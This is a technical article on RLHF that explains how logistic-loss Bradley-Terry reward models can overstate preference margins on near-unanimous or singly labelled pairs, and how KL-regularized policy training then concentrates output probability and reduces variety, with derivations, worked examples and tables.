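# Overconfident Bradley-Terry reward margins and the sharpening of KL-regularized policies

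## From pairwise judgments to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a pretrained language model to people's judgments of its answers. It usually has two stages. In the first, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores match those choices as well as possible. In the second, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The difference between two answers' scores represents the share of people who would prefer one to the other. If the reward model exaggerates that difference, the second stage may push the language model toward a few answers even where people would have been content with many.

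The method came to language models from robotics and games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 and included the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most later work follows the version that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used to improve summaries of Reddit posts.

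### Agreement rates and the Bradley-Terry model

For a prompt with two responses, A and B, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the agreement rate, p, as the probability that a randomly drawn member of the annotator population prefers A to B. A single label records the choice of one person drawn from that population, so it does not reveal p.

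The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links p to the scores. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A wins to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, then, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, works out, dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) leaves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity r_A − r_B is the reward margin. Nothing else about the scores matters: scores of 3 and 1 imply the same preference as scores of 103 and 101, namely 88% for A. The scale does matter. Scores of 6 and 2 imply 98%.

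Solving for the margin gives log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Agreement rate | Odds | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 100% | no dissent | infinite |

The conversion from agreement rate to reward margin is uneven. Going from an even split to 75% agreement takes a margin of 1.10, while going from 99% to 99.9% raises the margin by another 2.31. No finite margin corresponds to unanimity. Christiano and colleagues compare reward differences to differences in Elo chess ratings, which follow the same curve. One unit of margin equals about 174 Elo points.

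The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a fixed underlying value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and picks the higher total, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives the older Thurstone model, in which margins grow more slowly as agreement approaches 100%. The margin for 99% agreement is 2.1 times the margin for 90% under Bradley-Terry, but 1.8 times under Thurstone. The correct margin for a near-unanimous comparison therefore depends partly on which distribution is assumed. Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

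### The logistic loss

Developers choose the reward model's parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For one comparison this means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. This is the logistic loss. At a margin of zero it is 0.69. At a margin of 2.20 in favour of the chosen response it falls to 0.11, and at a margin of 2.20 in favour of the rejected one it rises to 2.30.

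Suppose ten annotators see the same pair, and nine choose A while one chooses B. The average loss over their ten labels is 0.40 if the model's margin for A is 1.10, 0.33 if it is 2.20, and 0.47 if it is 4.60. The loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or 2.20, which is the value the table gives for 90% agreement. In general, if a fraction p of annotators choose A, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, which is zero only when the model's implied probability σ(m) equals p. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers the human agreement rate when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, given plenty of labels on every pair and scores flexible enough to fit them.

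Sun and colleagues point out that a typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response is compared with only one other, once. They contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. With so few comparisons per response, a reward model has to generalize across them. Developers take an existing language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on all the comparisons together, so the margin on any one pair depends on what the network has learned from the others.

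Developers sometimes collect more labels per prompt, though this doesn't always bring more opinions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt and turned each ranking into all its pairwise comparisons, so every comparison from a ranking came from the same person. The strength of a preference is often lost too. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), annotators could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, binary choices. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent systems first take a majority vote, so a pair on which people split 60 to 40 enters the data looking exactly like a unanimous one.

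Average agreement between labelers doesn't determine how large margins should be on typical pairs. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This is the chance that two people make the same choice, p² + (1 − p)², rather than the agreement rate used above. If every pair were equally contested, 72.6% would imply that about 84% of labelers favour the better response, a margin of roughly 1.6. But the same figure could come from a dataset in which 45% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, where the right margins are infinite for the unanimous pairs and zero for the others. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated labels on the same pair.

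### Prompts with many acceptable responses

Many different poems would satisfy a request for a short poem about rain. A response is acceptable here if most annotators would consider it a good answer to the prompt, whether or not they would rank it first. When people compare two acceptable poems, one may still win 60% or 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin between 0.4 and 0.9. Nearly everyone prefers a poem to a string of gibberish, so a large margin is correct in that case. The variety of the policy's responses depends on the size of the margins among the acceptable ones.

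Such prompts are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the InstructGPT prompt data, against about 18% for classification and question answering, and one of the paper's sample instructions is "Write a story about a wise frog". *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human judgments on pairs of responses to open-ended queries and found that disagreement varied widely from pair to pair, with some pairs dividing annotators almost evenly. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier reported that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, particularly between similar outputs, and that they agreed only about 60% of the time when they chose the best of four responses themselves.

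But developers often want concentration. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. The paper gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a language model to repeat in half of its answers. A policy can settle on one answer to a factual question without losing anything of value, but it does lose something if it writes the same rain poem for everybody.

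### Training the policy against the reward

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. That distribution is the policy, π. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before reward training. In the second stage developers adjust the policy to maximize

(expected reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. Expected reward is the mean score of responses sampled from the policy. If it were the whole objective, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however slight its lead. The second term opposes this, and β sets its weight: a smaller β lets the reward count for more. Conventions differ here. Halpern and colleagues put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their large β is a small β in the notation above.

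We need two measures of a distribution to follow the trade-off. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. It equals minus the sum, over responses, of each probability times its logarithm. If only four rain poems existed, a policy that gave each of them 25% would have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. A policy that gave one poem 97% and the others 1% each would have an entropy of 0.17, about the same as a uniform choice among 1.2 poems.

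Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all responses, of the policy's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. If the reference gives each of four poems 25% and the trained policy gives them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the divergence is 0.97 × log(0.97/0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × log(0.01/0.25), or 1.22. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the first stage, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, minimizing the logistic loss also amounts to minimizing a KL divergence, between the observed frequencies of human choices and the model's predicted probabilities.

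The KL divergence heavily penalizes a policy for giving probability to responses that the reference almost never produces, but only lightly for dropping responses, so it only weakly discourages a loss of diversity. A policy that keeps half of the reference's probability mass, in the original proportions, and drops the rest has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, regardless of how many responses it drops. If it keeps only a hundredth of the mass, the divergence is 4.61.

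Developers have nonetheless counted on the KL penalty to preserve variety. Stiennon and colleagues say it acts as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and that it also keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe preserving diversity as one of its functions. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it for coherence, since their annotators judged only style.

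Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Such shifts don't affect the first stage either, so only the margins carry information from one stage to the next. Scaling the rewards does change the optimal policy, and doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 before training the policy, which breaks the link between a margin and an agreement rate unless β changes to match.

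With the four poems the trade-off fits in a few numbers. Let one poem have a margin m over each of the other three, which are tied, and let β be 1. Moving from 25% each to 97% on the favourite raises expected reward by 0.72m and costs 1.22 in divergence. If 75% of people prefer the favourite, m is 1.10, the gain is 0.79, and the move doesn't pay. If the reward model has the margin at 4.60, as though 99% preferred it, the gain is 3.31 and the move pays easily. At a β of 0.1 the cost shrinks to 0.12, and even the honest margin of 1.10 is enough. (The best policy of all multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β).)

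Some developers have used far smaller weights. The Anthropic paper used a KL weight of 0.001 and reported KL divergences typically below 100, so the whole penalty was usually less than 0.1. A reward margin of 0.1 corresponds to a pair where about 52% of people prefer the same response. The paper suggested that the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. It also reported that language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning typically have much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions.

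Two claims together could explain that observation, though either could be true without the other. The first is that the logistic loss makes margins too large, so that on real preference data, fitted score differences exceed log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the winning response. The second is that large margins make the policy too narrow by drawing probability away from acceptable responses that people like nearly as well. If so, margins that matched human agreement would leave noticeably more variety at the same β.

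## How reward gaps concentrate the optimal policy

For each prompt, a unique policy maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because of the exponential, a modest reward margin can greatly change the relative probability of two responses when β is small.

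### Deriving the tilted policy

Write r(y) for the reward of response y. Expected reward and KL divergence are both averages over responses sampled from π, so the objective for one prompt is a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Any number r equals β log exp(r/β). With that substitution β comes out in front of the sum and the logarithms merge:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)).

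The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are never negative, but they don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing each one by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now put Z π*(y) in place of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in the objective. Since log Z is the same for every response and the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, it separates out, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

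Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on π, so the first term is constant and J can increase only if the divergence between π and π* decreases. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) prove the result this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) instead sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, using a multiplier to keep the total at 1. This gives log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β plus a constant, so each extra point of reward adds 1/β to a response's log probability.

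The longer derivation also shows that any other policy π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes.

In the example of the four rain poems, the favourite wins 75% of comparisons with each of the others, so its margin is log 3. At β = 1 the weights are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the tilted policy gives the favourite 50% and the others 16.7% each. The policy that gave the favourite 97% has a divergence of 0.56 from this optimum, and its objective value is also 0.56 lower. At the exaggerated margin of 4.60, the weights are 99, 1, 1 and 1, and the optimal policy gives the favourite 97%.

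### From human odds to policy odds

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are the reference odds times a factor that depends only on their reward margin and β, so other responses don't affect them. DPO uses the same equation in reverse. Zhao shows that β times the change in log odds from reference to policy equals the reward margin, so a developer can fit margins by adjusting the policy directly. The formula therefore also applies to DPO's optimum.

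If the rewards satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly, exp(r_A − r_B) is the human odds, p/(1 − p). The factor then becomes

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

the human odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy's odds are the reference odds times the human odds. At β = 0.5 the human odds are squared, and at β = 0.1 they go to the tenth power. A 60:40 preference has odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is 57.7. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability, the preferred one gets 60% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 98.3% at β = 0.1.

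The table applies the rule to other pairs with equal reference odds. Each entry is the preferred response's share of the pair's probability.

| Agreement rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 73.2% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.998% | over 99.999% |

All these margins match the agreement rate exactly. At β = 0.1, even a 55:45 preference, which a survey could easily miss, reduces the less popular response to 12%. Overconfidence concentrates the policy further. If people split 60:40 but the reward model implies 75:25, the less popular response gets 25% instead of 40% at β = 1, and 0.4% instead of 11.6% at β = 0.2.

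*RLVF* (2024), a paper on teaching language models from written feedback, includes a worked example of the rule. Preferred responses come from a distribution π⁺ and rejected responses from π⁻, which is also the reference. The exact Bradley-Terry reward is then log(π⁺(y)/π⁻(y)), up to a constant, and the tilted policy multiplies π⁻ by the ratio π⁺/π⁻ raised to the power 1/β. The result is π⁺ itself at β = 1, but the policy overshoots π⁺ at smaller β. If a response is twice as likely under π⁺ as under π⁻, the factor multiplying π⁻ is 4 at β = 0.5 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

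The reference odds still count. If the reference favours A by 3 to 1 and 60% of people prefer B, the tilted policy gives A 67% of the pair's probability at β = 1 but only 5% at β = 0.1. (An uneven reference can cause a lack of variety by itself, whatever the margins.)

Pairs understate how the formula works on a prompt with many acceptable responses, because a favourite has to outweigh all the alternatives together. Suppose the reference gives n responses equal probability, one of them has a margin m over each of the others, and the others tie among themselves. The favourite's share is

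exp(m/β) / (exp(m/β) + n − 1).

With 100 responses and β = 0.1, if the top response wins 71.5% of its comparisons, a reward margin of only 0.92, the optimal policy gives it 99% of the probability. At β = 1, the same response gets 2.5%, and it would need to win 99.99% of its comparisons to reach 99%.

Solving the formula for the margin that gives the favourite a share s produces

m = β [log(n − 1) + log(s / (1 − s))].

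The margin needed for the preferred response to reach a given share grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so adding alternatives gives only limited protection against concentration. At β = 0.1, going from 100 responses to a million raises the margin needed for a 99% share from 0.92 to 1.84, or from 71.5% agreement to 86%. Extra alternatives do help when the margin is small. At the same β, a response preferred with 60% agreement gets a 98.3% share when there is one alternative, but 37% among 100 responses and 5.5% among 1,000.

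Since scaling all the rewards is equivalent to changing β, a developer who tunes β by watching the results may unknowingly cancel a uniform inflation of the margins. The cancellation is exact if the objective is instead to maximize reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence, as in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). When the cap binds, the optimum is again a tilted policy, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap. Doubling all the rewards then doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged. But if the reward model inflates some margins more than others, no single β can undo the distortion.

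### Divergence and entropy as β falls

Let λ = 1/β, which is zero when the policy equals the reference and grows as the reward counts for more. (Phan and colleagues, among others, write β for this quantity.) Let π_λ be the tilted policy, and let ψ(λ) = log Z = log Σ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)). *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, as λ increases, the KL divergence of π_λ from the reference grows at a rate of λ times the variance of the reward under π_λ.

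1. Differentiating ψ with respect to λ brings down a factor of r(y) inside the sum, so ψ′(λ) = Σ π_λ(y) r(y), which is the mean reward under π_λ.
2. As λ rises, each probability π_λ(y) changes at the rate π_λ(y) × (r(y) − mean reward). The mean reward therefore grows at the rate Σ π_λ(y) (r(y) − mean reward) r(y), which is the variance of the reward. So ψ″(λ) = Var(r).
3. The log ratio of π_λ(y) to π_ref(y) is λ r(y) − ψ(λ). Averaging it over π_λ gives KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) = λ ψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).
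4. Differentiating this gives ψ′ + λψ″ − ψ′, and the two ψ′ terms cancel, leaving λ Var(r).

A variance is never negative, so the divergence never falls as β shrinks. It grows quickly while the policy spreads probability over responses with different rewards, and it levels off once nearly all the probability is on responses with the same reward. By steps 2 and 4, mean reward grows at rate Var(r) and divergence at rate λ Var(r), so at the optimum a small increase in divergence raises mean reward by β times as much.

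In the four-poem example with 75% agreement, the divergence is 0.14 at β = 1, 0.55 at β = 0.5, 1.31 at β = 0.2 and 1.39 at β = 0.1. Lowering β further cannot raise it above log 4, or 1.39, the divergence of a policy that always writes the favourite. In general, the upper limit is minus the logarithm of the reference probability of the top-scoring responses.

When λ is small, the policy stays close to the reference, so the variance is close to its value under the reference and the divergence is about ½λ² times that variance. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same approximation. In this region, doubling every margin roughly quadruples the divergence.

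Divergence from the reference and loss of variety, which entropy measures, generally differ, but they are equivalent when the reference is uniform. With N equally likely responses, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log N − entropy, so every unit of divergence is a unit of entropy lost. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) also notes that a KL penalty toward a uniform reference acts as an ordinary entropy bonus, up to a constant. With a uniform reference, entropy falls at the rate λ Var(r) as λ increases, until only the responses tied for the highest reward remain.

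Language models don't start from a uniform distribution. In the general case the rate of change of entropy with λ is

−λ Var(r) − Cov(log π_ref, r),

with both terms taken under the current policy. The covariance measures whether the responses that the reference already favours are also the ones with high reward. Near λ = 0 the variance term vanishes, and the covariance alone decides the direction. If the reference favours high-reward responses, entropy falls from the start. If high rewards go mainly to rare responses, the tilt first moves probability from common responses to rare ones, which evens out the distribution and raises its entropy. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a matching first-order result for a single training update: entropy falls when the log probabilities of the current policy and the rewards have a positive covariance, and rises when the covariance is negative.

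Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference policy produces the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10% of the time, but 60% of people prefer the rare one.

| β | Share of the rare response | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 10% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 45.8% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.02 | 2.28 |

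As the tilt toward reward strengthens, entropy doubles and then collapses, while the KL divergence from the reference keeps rising. At β = 0.1 the policy has higher entropy than the reference, though its most likely output has changed. A moderate tilt can therefore make outputs more varied, so a developer can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether variety has gone up or down.

In a numerical experiment, Phan and colleagues fixed a base distribution over eight outputs, few enough to compute every divergence exactly, and tried four reward profiles with rewards between 0 and 1. The profiles ranged from one that gave high rewards to likely outputs to one that gave them to rare outputs. At the same λ, the divergence was relatively small when the high-reward outputs were likely under the base distribution and substantially larger when they were rare. The ceiling described above explains much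 of this difference. The divergence can't exceed 0.69 if the best response starts with half the probability, or 6.9 if it starts with a thousandth.

### Tied responses and bounded rewards

When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor in their odds is exp(0) = 1, so for any β > 0 their odds are the same as under the reference policy. The same is true within larger groups. If twenty poems have the same reward, the optimal policy may change the group's total probability, but not the poems' relative probabilities, so the variety within the group stays the same.

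Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a version of this for a training algorithm as well as for the ideal optimum. Their policy chooses among K good actions, each with reward 1, and one bad action with reward 0. They train it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that samples an action and raises its probability in proportion to the reward, and they subtract a KL penalty toward the initial policy. If training converges, the good actions keep their initial proportions relative to each other. At a point of convergence, r − β log(π/π_ref) has to be the same for every action, and equal rewards then force equal ratios to the reference. (The printed proof has the wrong sign on the KL term, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

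Without the penalty, however, Dang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, both REINFORCE and GRPO, which scores each sample against others from the same batch, end up on a single good action with probability 1. The good actions have zero margin over one another, but the algorithm happens to sample one of them a little more often early on, which raises its probability and leads to more samples of it. Collapse onto one answer therefore isn't enough to show that a reward model had large margins.

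A developer can also use the odds formula to see which margins to worry about. The only margin that affects the odds between two acceptable poems is the one between those two, so a severe penalty for gibberish doesn't narrow the choice among poems.

Real acceptable responses rarely tie exactly, but small gaps have small effects. Suppose the highest reward for a prompt exceeds the lowest by R. Then the margin between any two responses is at most R, and the tilt can change the odds between them by a factor of at most exp(R/β). If the lowest reward is a, every term in Z carries a factor of at least exp(a/β), so Z is at least exp(a/β), while the numerator is at most π_ref(y) exp((a + R)/β). The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) therefore can't exceed exp(R/β) either. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it can't exceed R/β. Phan and colleagues also state this bound and warn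 that it can be loose, because it doesn't depend on which responses the reference favours. In their eight-output experiment, the bound was identical for all four reward profiles.

The variance identity gives a tighter bound than R/β when R is below 8β. A quantity with range R has variance at most R²/4, and integrating s × R²/4 from s = 0 to s = λ gives a bound of λ²R²/8, or R²/(8β²). For the four poems with a margin of 1.10 at β = 1, the true divergence is 0.144, this bound is 0.151, and R/β is 1.10.

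These bounds also apply within the acceptable set alone, because the rewards of other responses don't affect the proportions among acceptable ones. If the reference is uniform over N acceptable responses whose rewards span a range of R, the entropy among them is at least log N − R/β, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among N × exp(−R/β) responses.

How much a cap on reward margins limits the tilt depends on β. If the rewards span 2.20, so that the most lopsided comparison has 90% agreement, the tilt is at most a factor of 9 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 3.5 billion, too large to offer practical protection. To keep the factor to 9 at β = 0.1, the rewards would have to lie within 0.22 of each other, so that no pair was more lopsided than about 55:45.

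### Why trained policies may differ from the optimum

The results above describe an exact optimum, which practical training only approximates. Zhao calls the theorem an "idealized finite-action calculation". PPO, the algorithm in much early RLHF work, samples responses, scores them, subtracts a KL penalty and updates the policy in small steps. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods, GRPO and similar algorithms optimize surrogate objectives that are similar but not identical to the regularized objective. The tilted policy also assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted independently. In a language model, all of these probabilities come from the same parameters, so raising the probability of one response tends to raise the probability of others like it.

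A small β makes it harder to predict how far a trained policy will be from the optimum. A policy π falls short of the optimal objective value by β KL(π ‖ π*), so at β = 0.001, the weight in the Anthropic paper, a policy with a divergence of 100 from the optimum loses only 0.1. At that weight, the exact optimum would multiply the odds by about 22,000 for a margin of 0.01, which corresponds to 50.25% agreement. Training runs seem unlikely to get close to such a policy, and the number of training steps probably affects the final policy more than β does. The formula still shows the direction in which larger margins push the policy, but at very small β it doesn't reliably predict the final probabilities.

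Developers can also approximate the tilted policy without training. In Soft Best-of-N, the developer samples N responses from the reference and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted policy, but with finite N it falls short of it. Phan and colleagues prove that for any N the output distribution diverges from the reference no more than the tilted policy does. Its divergence also can't exceed log N, or 2.77 for 16 samples.

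Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, note that tilting a frozen reference can preserve or reweight its modes but cannot create new ones. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so in principle a large enough reward could make almost any response likely. But Zhao observes that particular sequences can have astronomically small probabilities, and a sampler will almost never produce them for training to reinforce.

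The formula also assigns a separate probability to each exact string, so it treats two poems that differ by a comma as different responses, though readers would consider them the same. If a reward model scores content and ignores wording, many phrasings of the same answer will share the top reward, and the policy will keep them in their reference proportions. The policy may then have high entropy over strings and still give everyone essentially the same poem.

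The number of ways to phrase an answer also affects which answer gets the most probability. If 1,000 responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, a response preferred over each of the others with 60% agreement gets 5.5% of the probability. If 50 of the 1,000 are phrasings of that favourite answer, all with the same reward, together they get 75%, or 1.5% each. Counting distinct strings would then suggest healthy variety, although three out of four users would receive the same answer.

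## Why the logistic loss inflates margins on near-unanimous comparisons

If p is the probability that a person prefers the first response in a pair, the right reward margin is log(p/(1 − p)). The logistic loss recovers this margin when many people have judged the pair and the reward model can fit their preferences, but preference datasets rarely have many judgments per pair. If all the labels on a pair agree, no finite margin minimizes the loss, and the learned margin depends on how long training runs and which other pairs the dataset contains.

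### When every label agrees

At a margin of m for response A, the slope of the average loss is σ(m) minus the share of labels that favour A. If every label favours A, the slope is −1/(1 + exp(m)), which is −0.5 at a margin of 0, −0.1 at 2.20, −0.01 at 4.60 and −0.001 at 6.91. The slope is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Its size shrinks roughly as exp(−m), so the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If gradient descent adjusts only this margin, starting at 0 with a step size of 1, the margin reaches 2.20 after about 10 steps, 4.60 after about 100 and 6.91 after about 1,000. The implied agreement rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% on the same labels.

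A few dissenting labels make the best margin finite, but the loss only weakly penalizes overshooting it. On a pair where 99% of people agree, a margin that is 2.31 too large, the difference in log-odds between 99% and 99.9% agreement, adds 0.014 to the average loss. On a pair where people split 60 to 40, the same error adds 0.48, about 34 times as much.

### Real consensus and small samples

All the labels on a pair may agree because nearly everyone prefers A, in which case a large margin is correct, or because the developer asked only a few people. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives the example of a pair on which 80% of people prefer one response. A handful of labels can easily all favour that response, and the fitted preference is then 100%.

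The chance that n independent labels all agree is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this formula to work out when a set of comparisons yields finite scores.

| Agreement rate | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
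| 99% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

If five annotators all choose A, the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the value that makes the observed labels most probable, is 5/5, and the margin is infinite. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p before any labels arrive. With a uniform prior, the mean of p after five votes for A is 6/7, or 86%, which corresponds to a margin of log 6, or 1.79. In general, n unanimous votes give a mean of (n + 1)/(n + 2) and a margin of log(n + 1). One vote gives a margin of 0.69, and the mean reaches 99% only after 98 unanimous votes.

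A margin of 1.79 isn't the only defensible estimate. Averaging the margin over the same distribution, instead of averaging p and then converting, gives 2.28. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on lopsided pairs, gives an average p of 92% and a margin of 2.40. But using the most probable value of p under the uniform prior, rather than the average, again gives 100% and an infinite margin.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous. If 10,000 pairs each have a true agreement rate of 60% and one annotator, about 6,000 labels will favour the response that most people prefer, and about 4,000 will favour the other. A reward model that can't tell these pairs apart has to give them all the same margin, and the loss is lowest at 0.41, the correct log-odds for 60% agreement. A model with enough capacity to memorize the pairs can reach a lower loss by making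 all 10,000 margins large, including the 4,000 that point the wrong way.

When each pair has a single label, the only evidence about agreement rates comes from pooling similar pairs. Azar and colleagues note that the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. But more data helps only if the reward model has to generalize across pairs and can't memorize each new one.

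### When Bradley-Terry scores are finite

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) restates a condition for finite scores that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957. A unique set of finite scores exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two non-empty groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second.

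*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition using a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. The scores are finite if you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no response in group L has ever beaten one in group W. Adding a positive constant to every score in W leaves the margins within each group unchanged and raises the margin of every response in W over every response in L. If there are any comparisons between the groups, the loss keeps falling as the constant grows, so no finite scores minimize it. If there are none, the loss doesn't change, and the data don't determine the gap between the groups.

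Suppose three poems are compared in pairs, with one label per pair. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the scores that minimize the logistic loss are equal. If A beat both of the others and B beat C, the margins that minimize it are all infinite. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe infinite margins in terms of probabilities, where the estimated chance of a win can be exactly 0 or 1.

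A dataset in which each response appears in one comparison, with one label, fails the condition everywhere, because no winner has lost, no loser has won, and no comparison connects one pair to another. A ranking by one person also fails it. The InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, which yields up to 36 comparisons, but within one labeler's ranking no response beats one ranked above it. Separate scores for those responses would still have infinite gaps.

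Repeated labels from different people would help, though it may take many of them. *Convergence analysis* gives a lower bound on the chance that every pair has at least one vote in each direction, which is enough for finite scores. With n responses, at least L labels on each pair, and a strongest response κ times as strong as the weakest, the chance is at least

1 − n(n − 1) × (κ/(1 + κ))^L.

For four responses, the best of which beats the worst 90% of the time (κ = 9), 53 labels on each of the six pairs are enough to make the scores finite with at least 95% probability. The bound is conservative because the arrows can connect all the responses even if some pairs are unanimous.

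Near-unanimous pairs also provide less information per label. In Bong and Rinaldo's analysis, the information one comparison gives about a margin is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 at 90% agreement and 0.0099 at 99%, so estimating the margin of a 99% pair as precisely as that of an evenly split pair takes about 25 times as many labels.

### Margin growth during training

A reward model scores every response with the same weights rather than fitting a separate score for each one. Its last layer takes the dot product of a weight vector and a vector of features computed from the prompt and response, so the margin on a pair is the dot product of the weights and the difference between the two feature vectors. If the features are fixed, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on those differences. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the model to a 1973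 paper by Springall.

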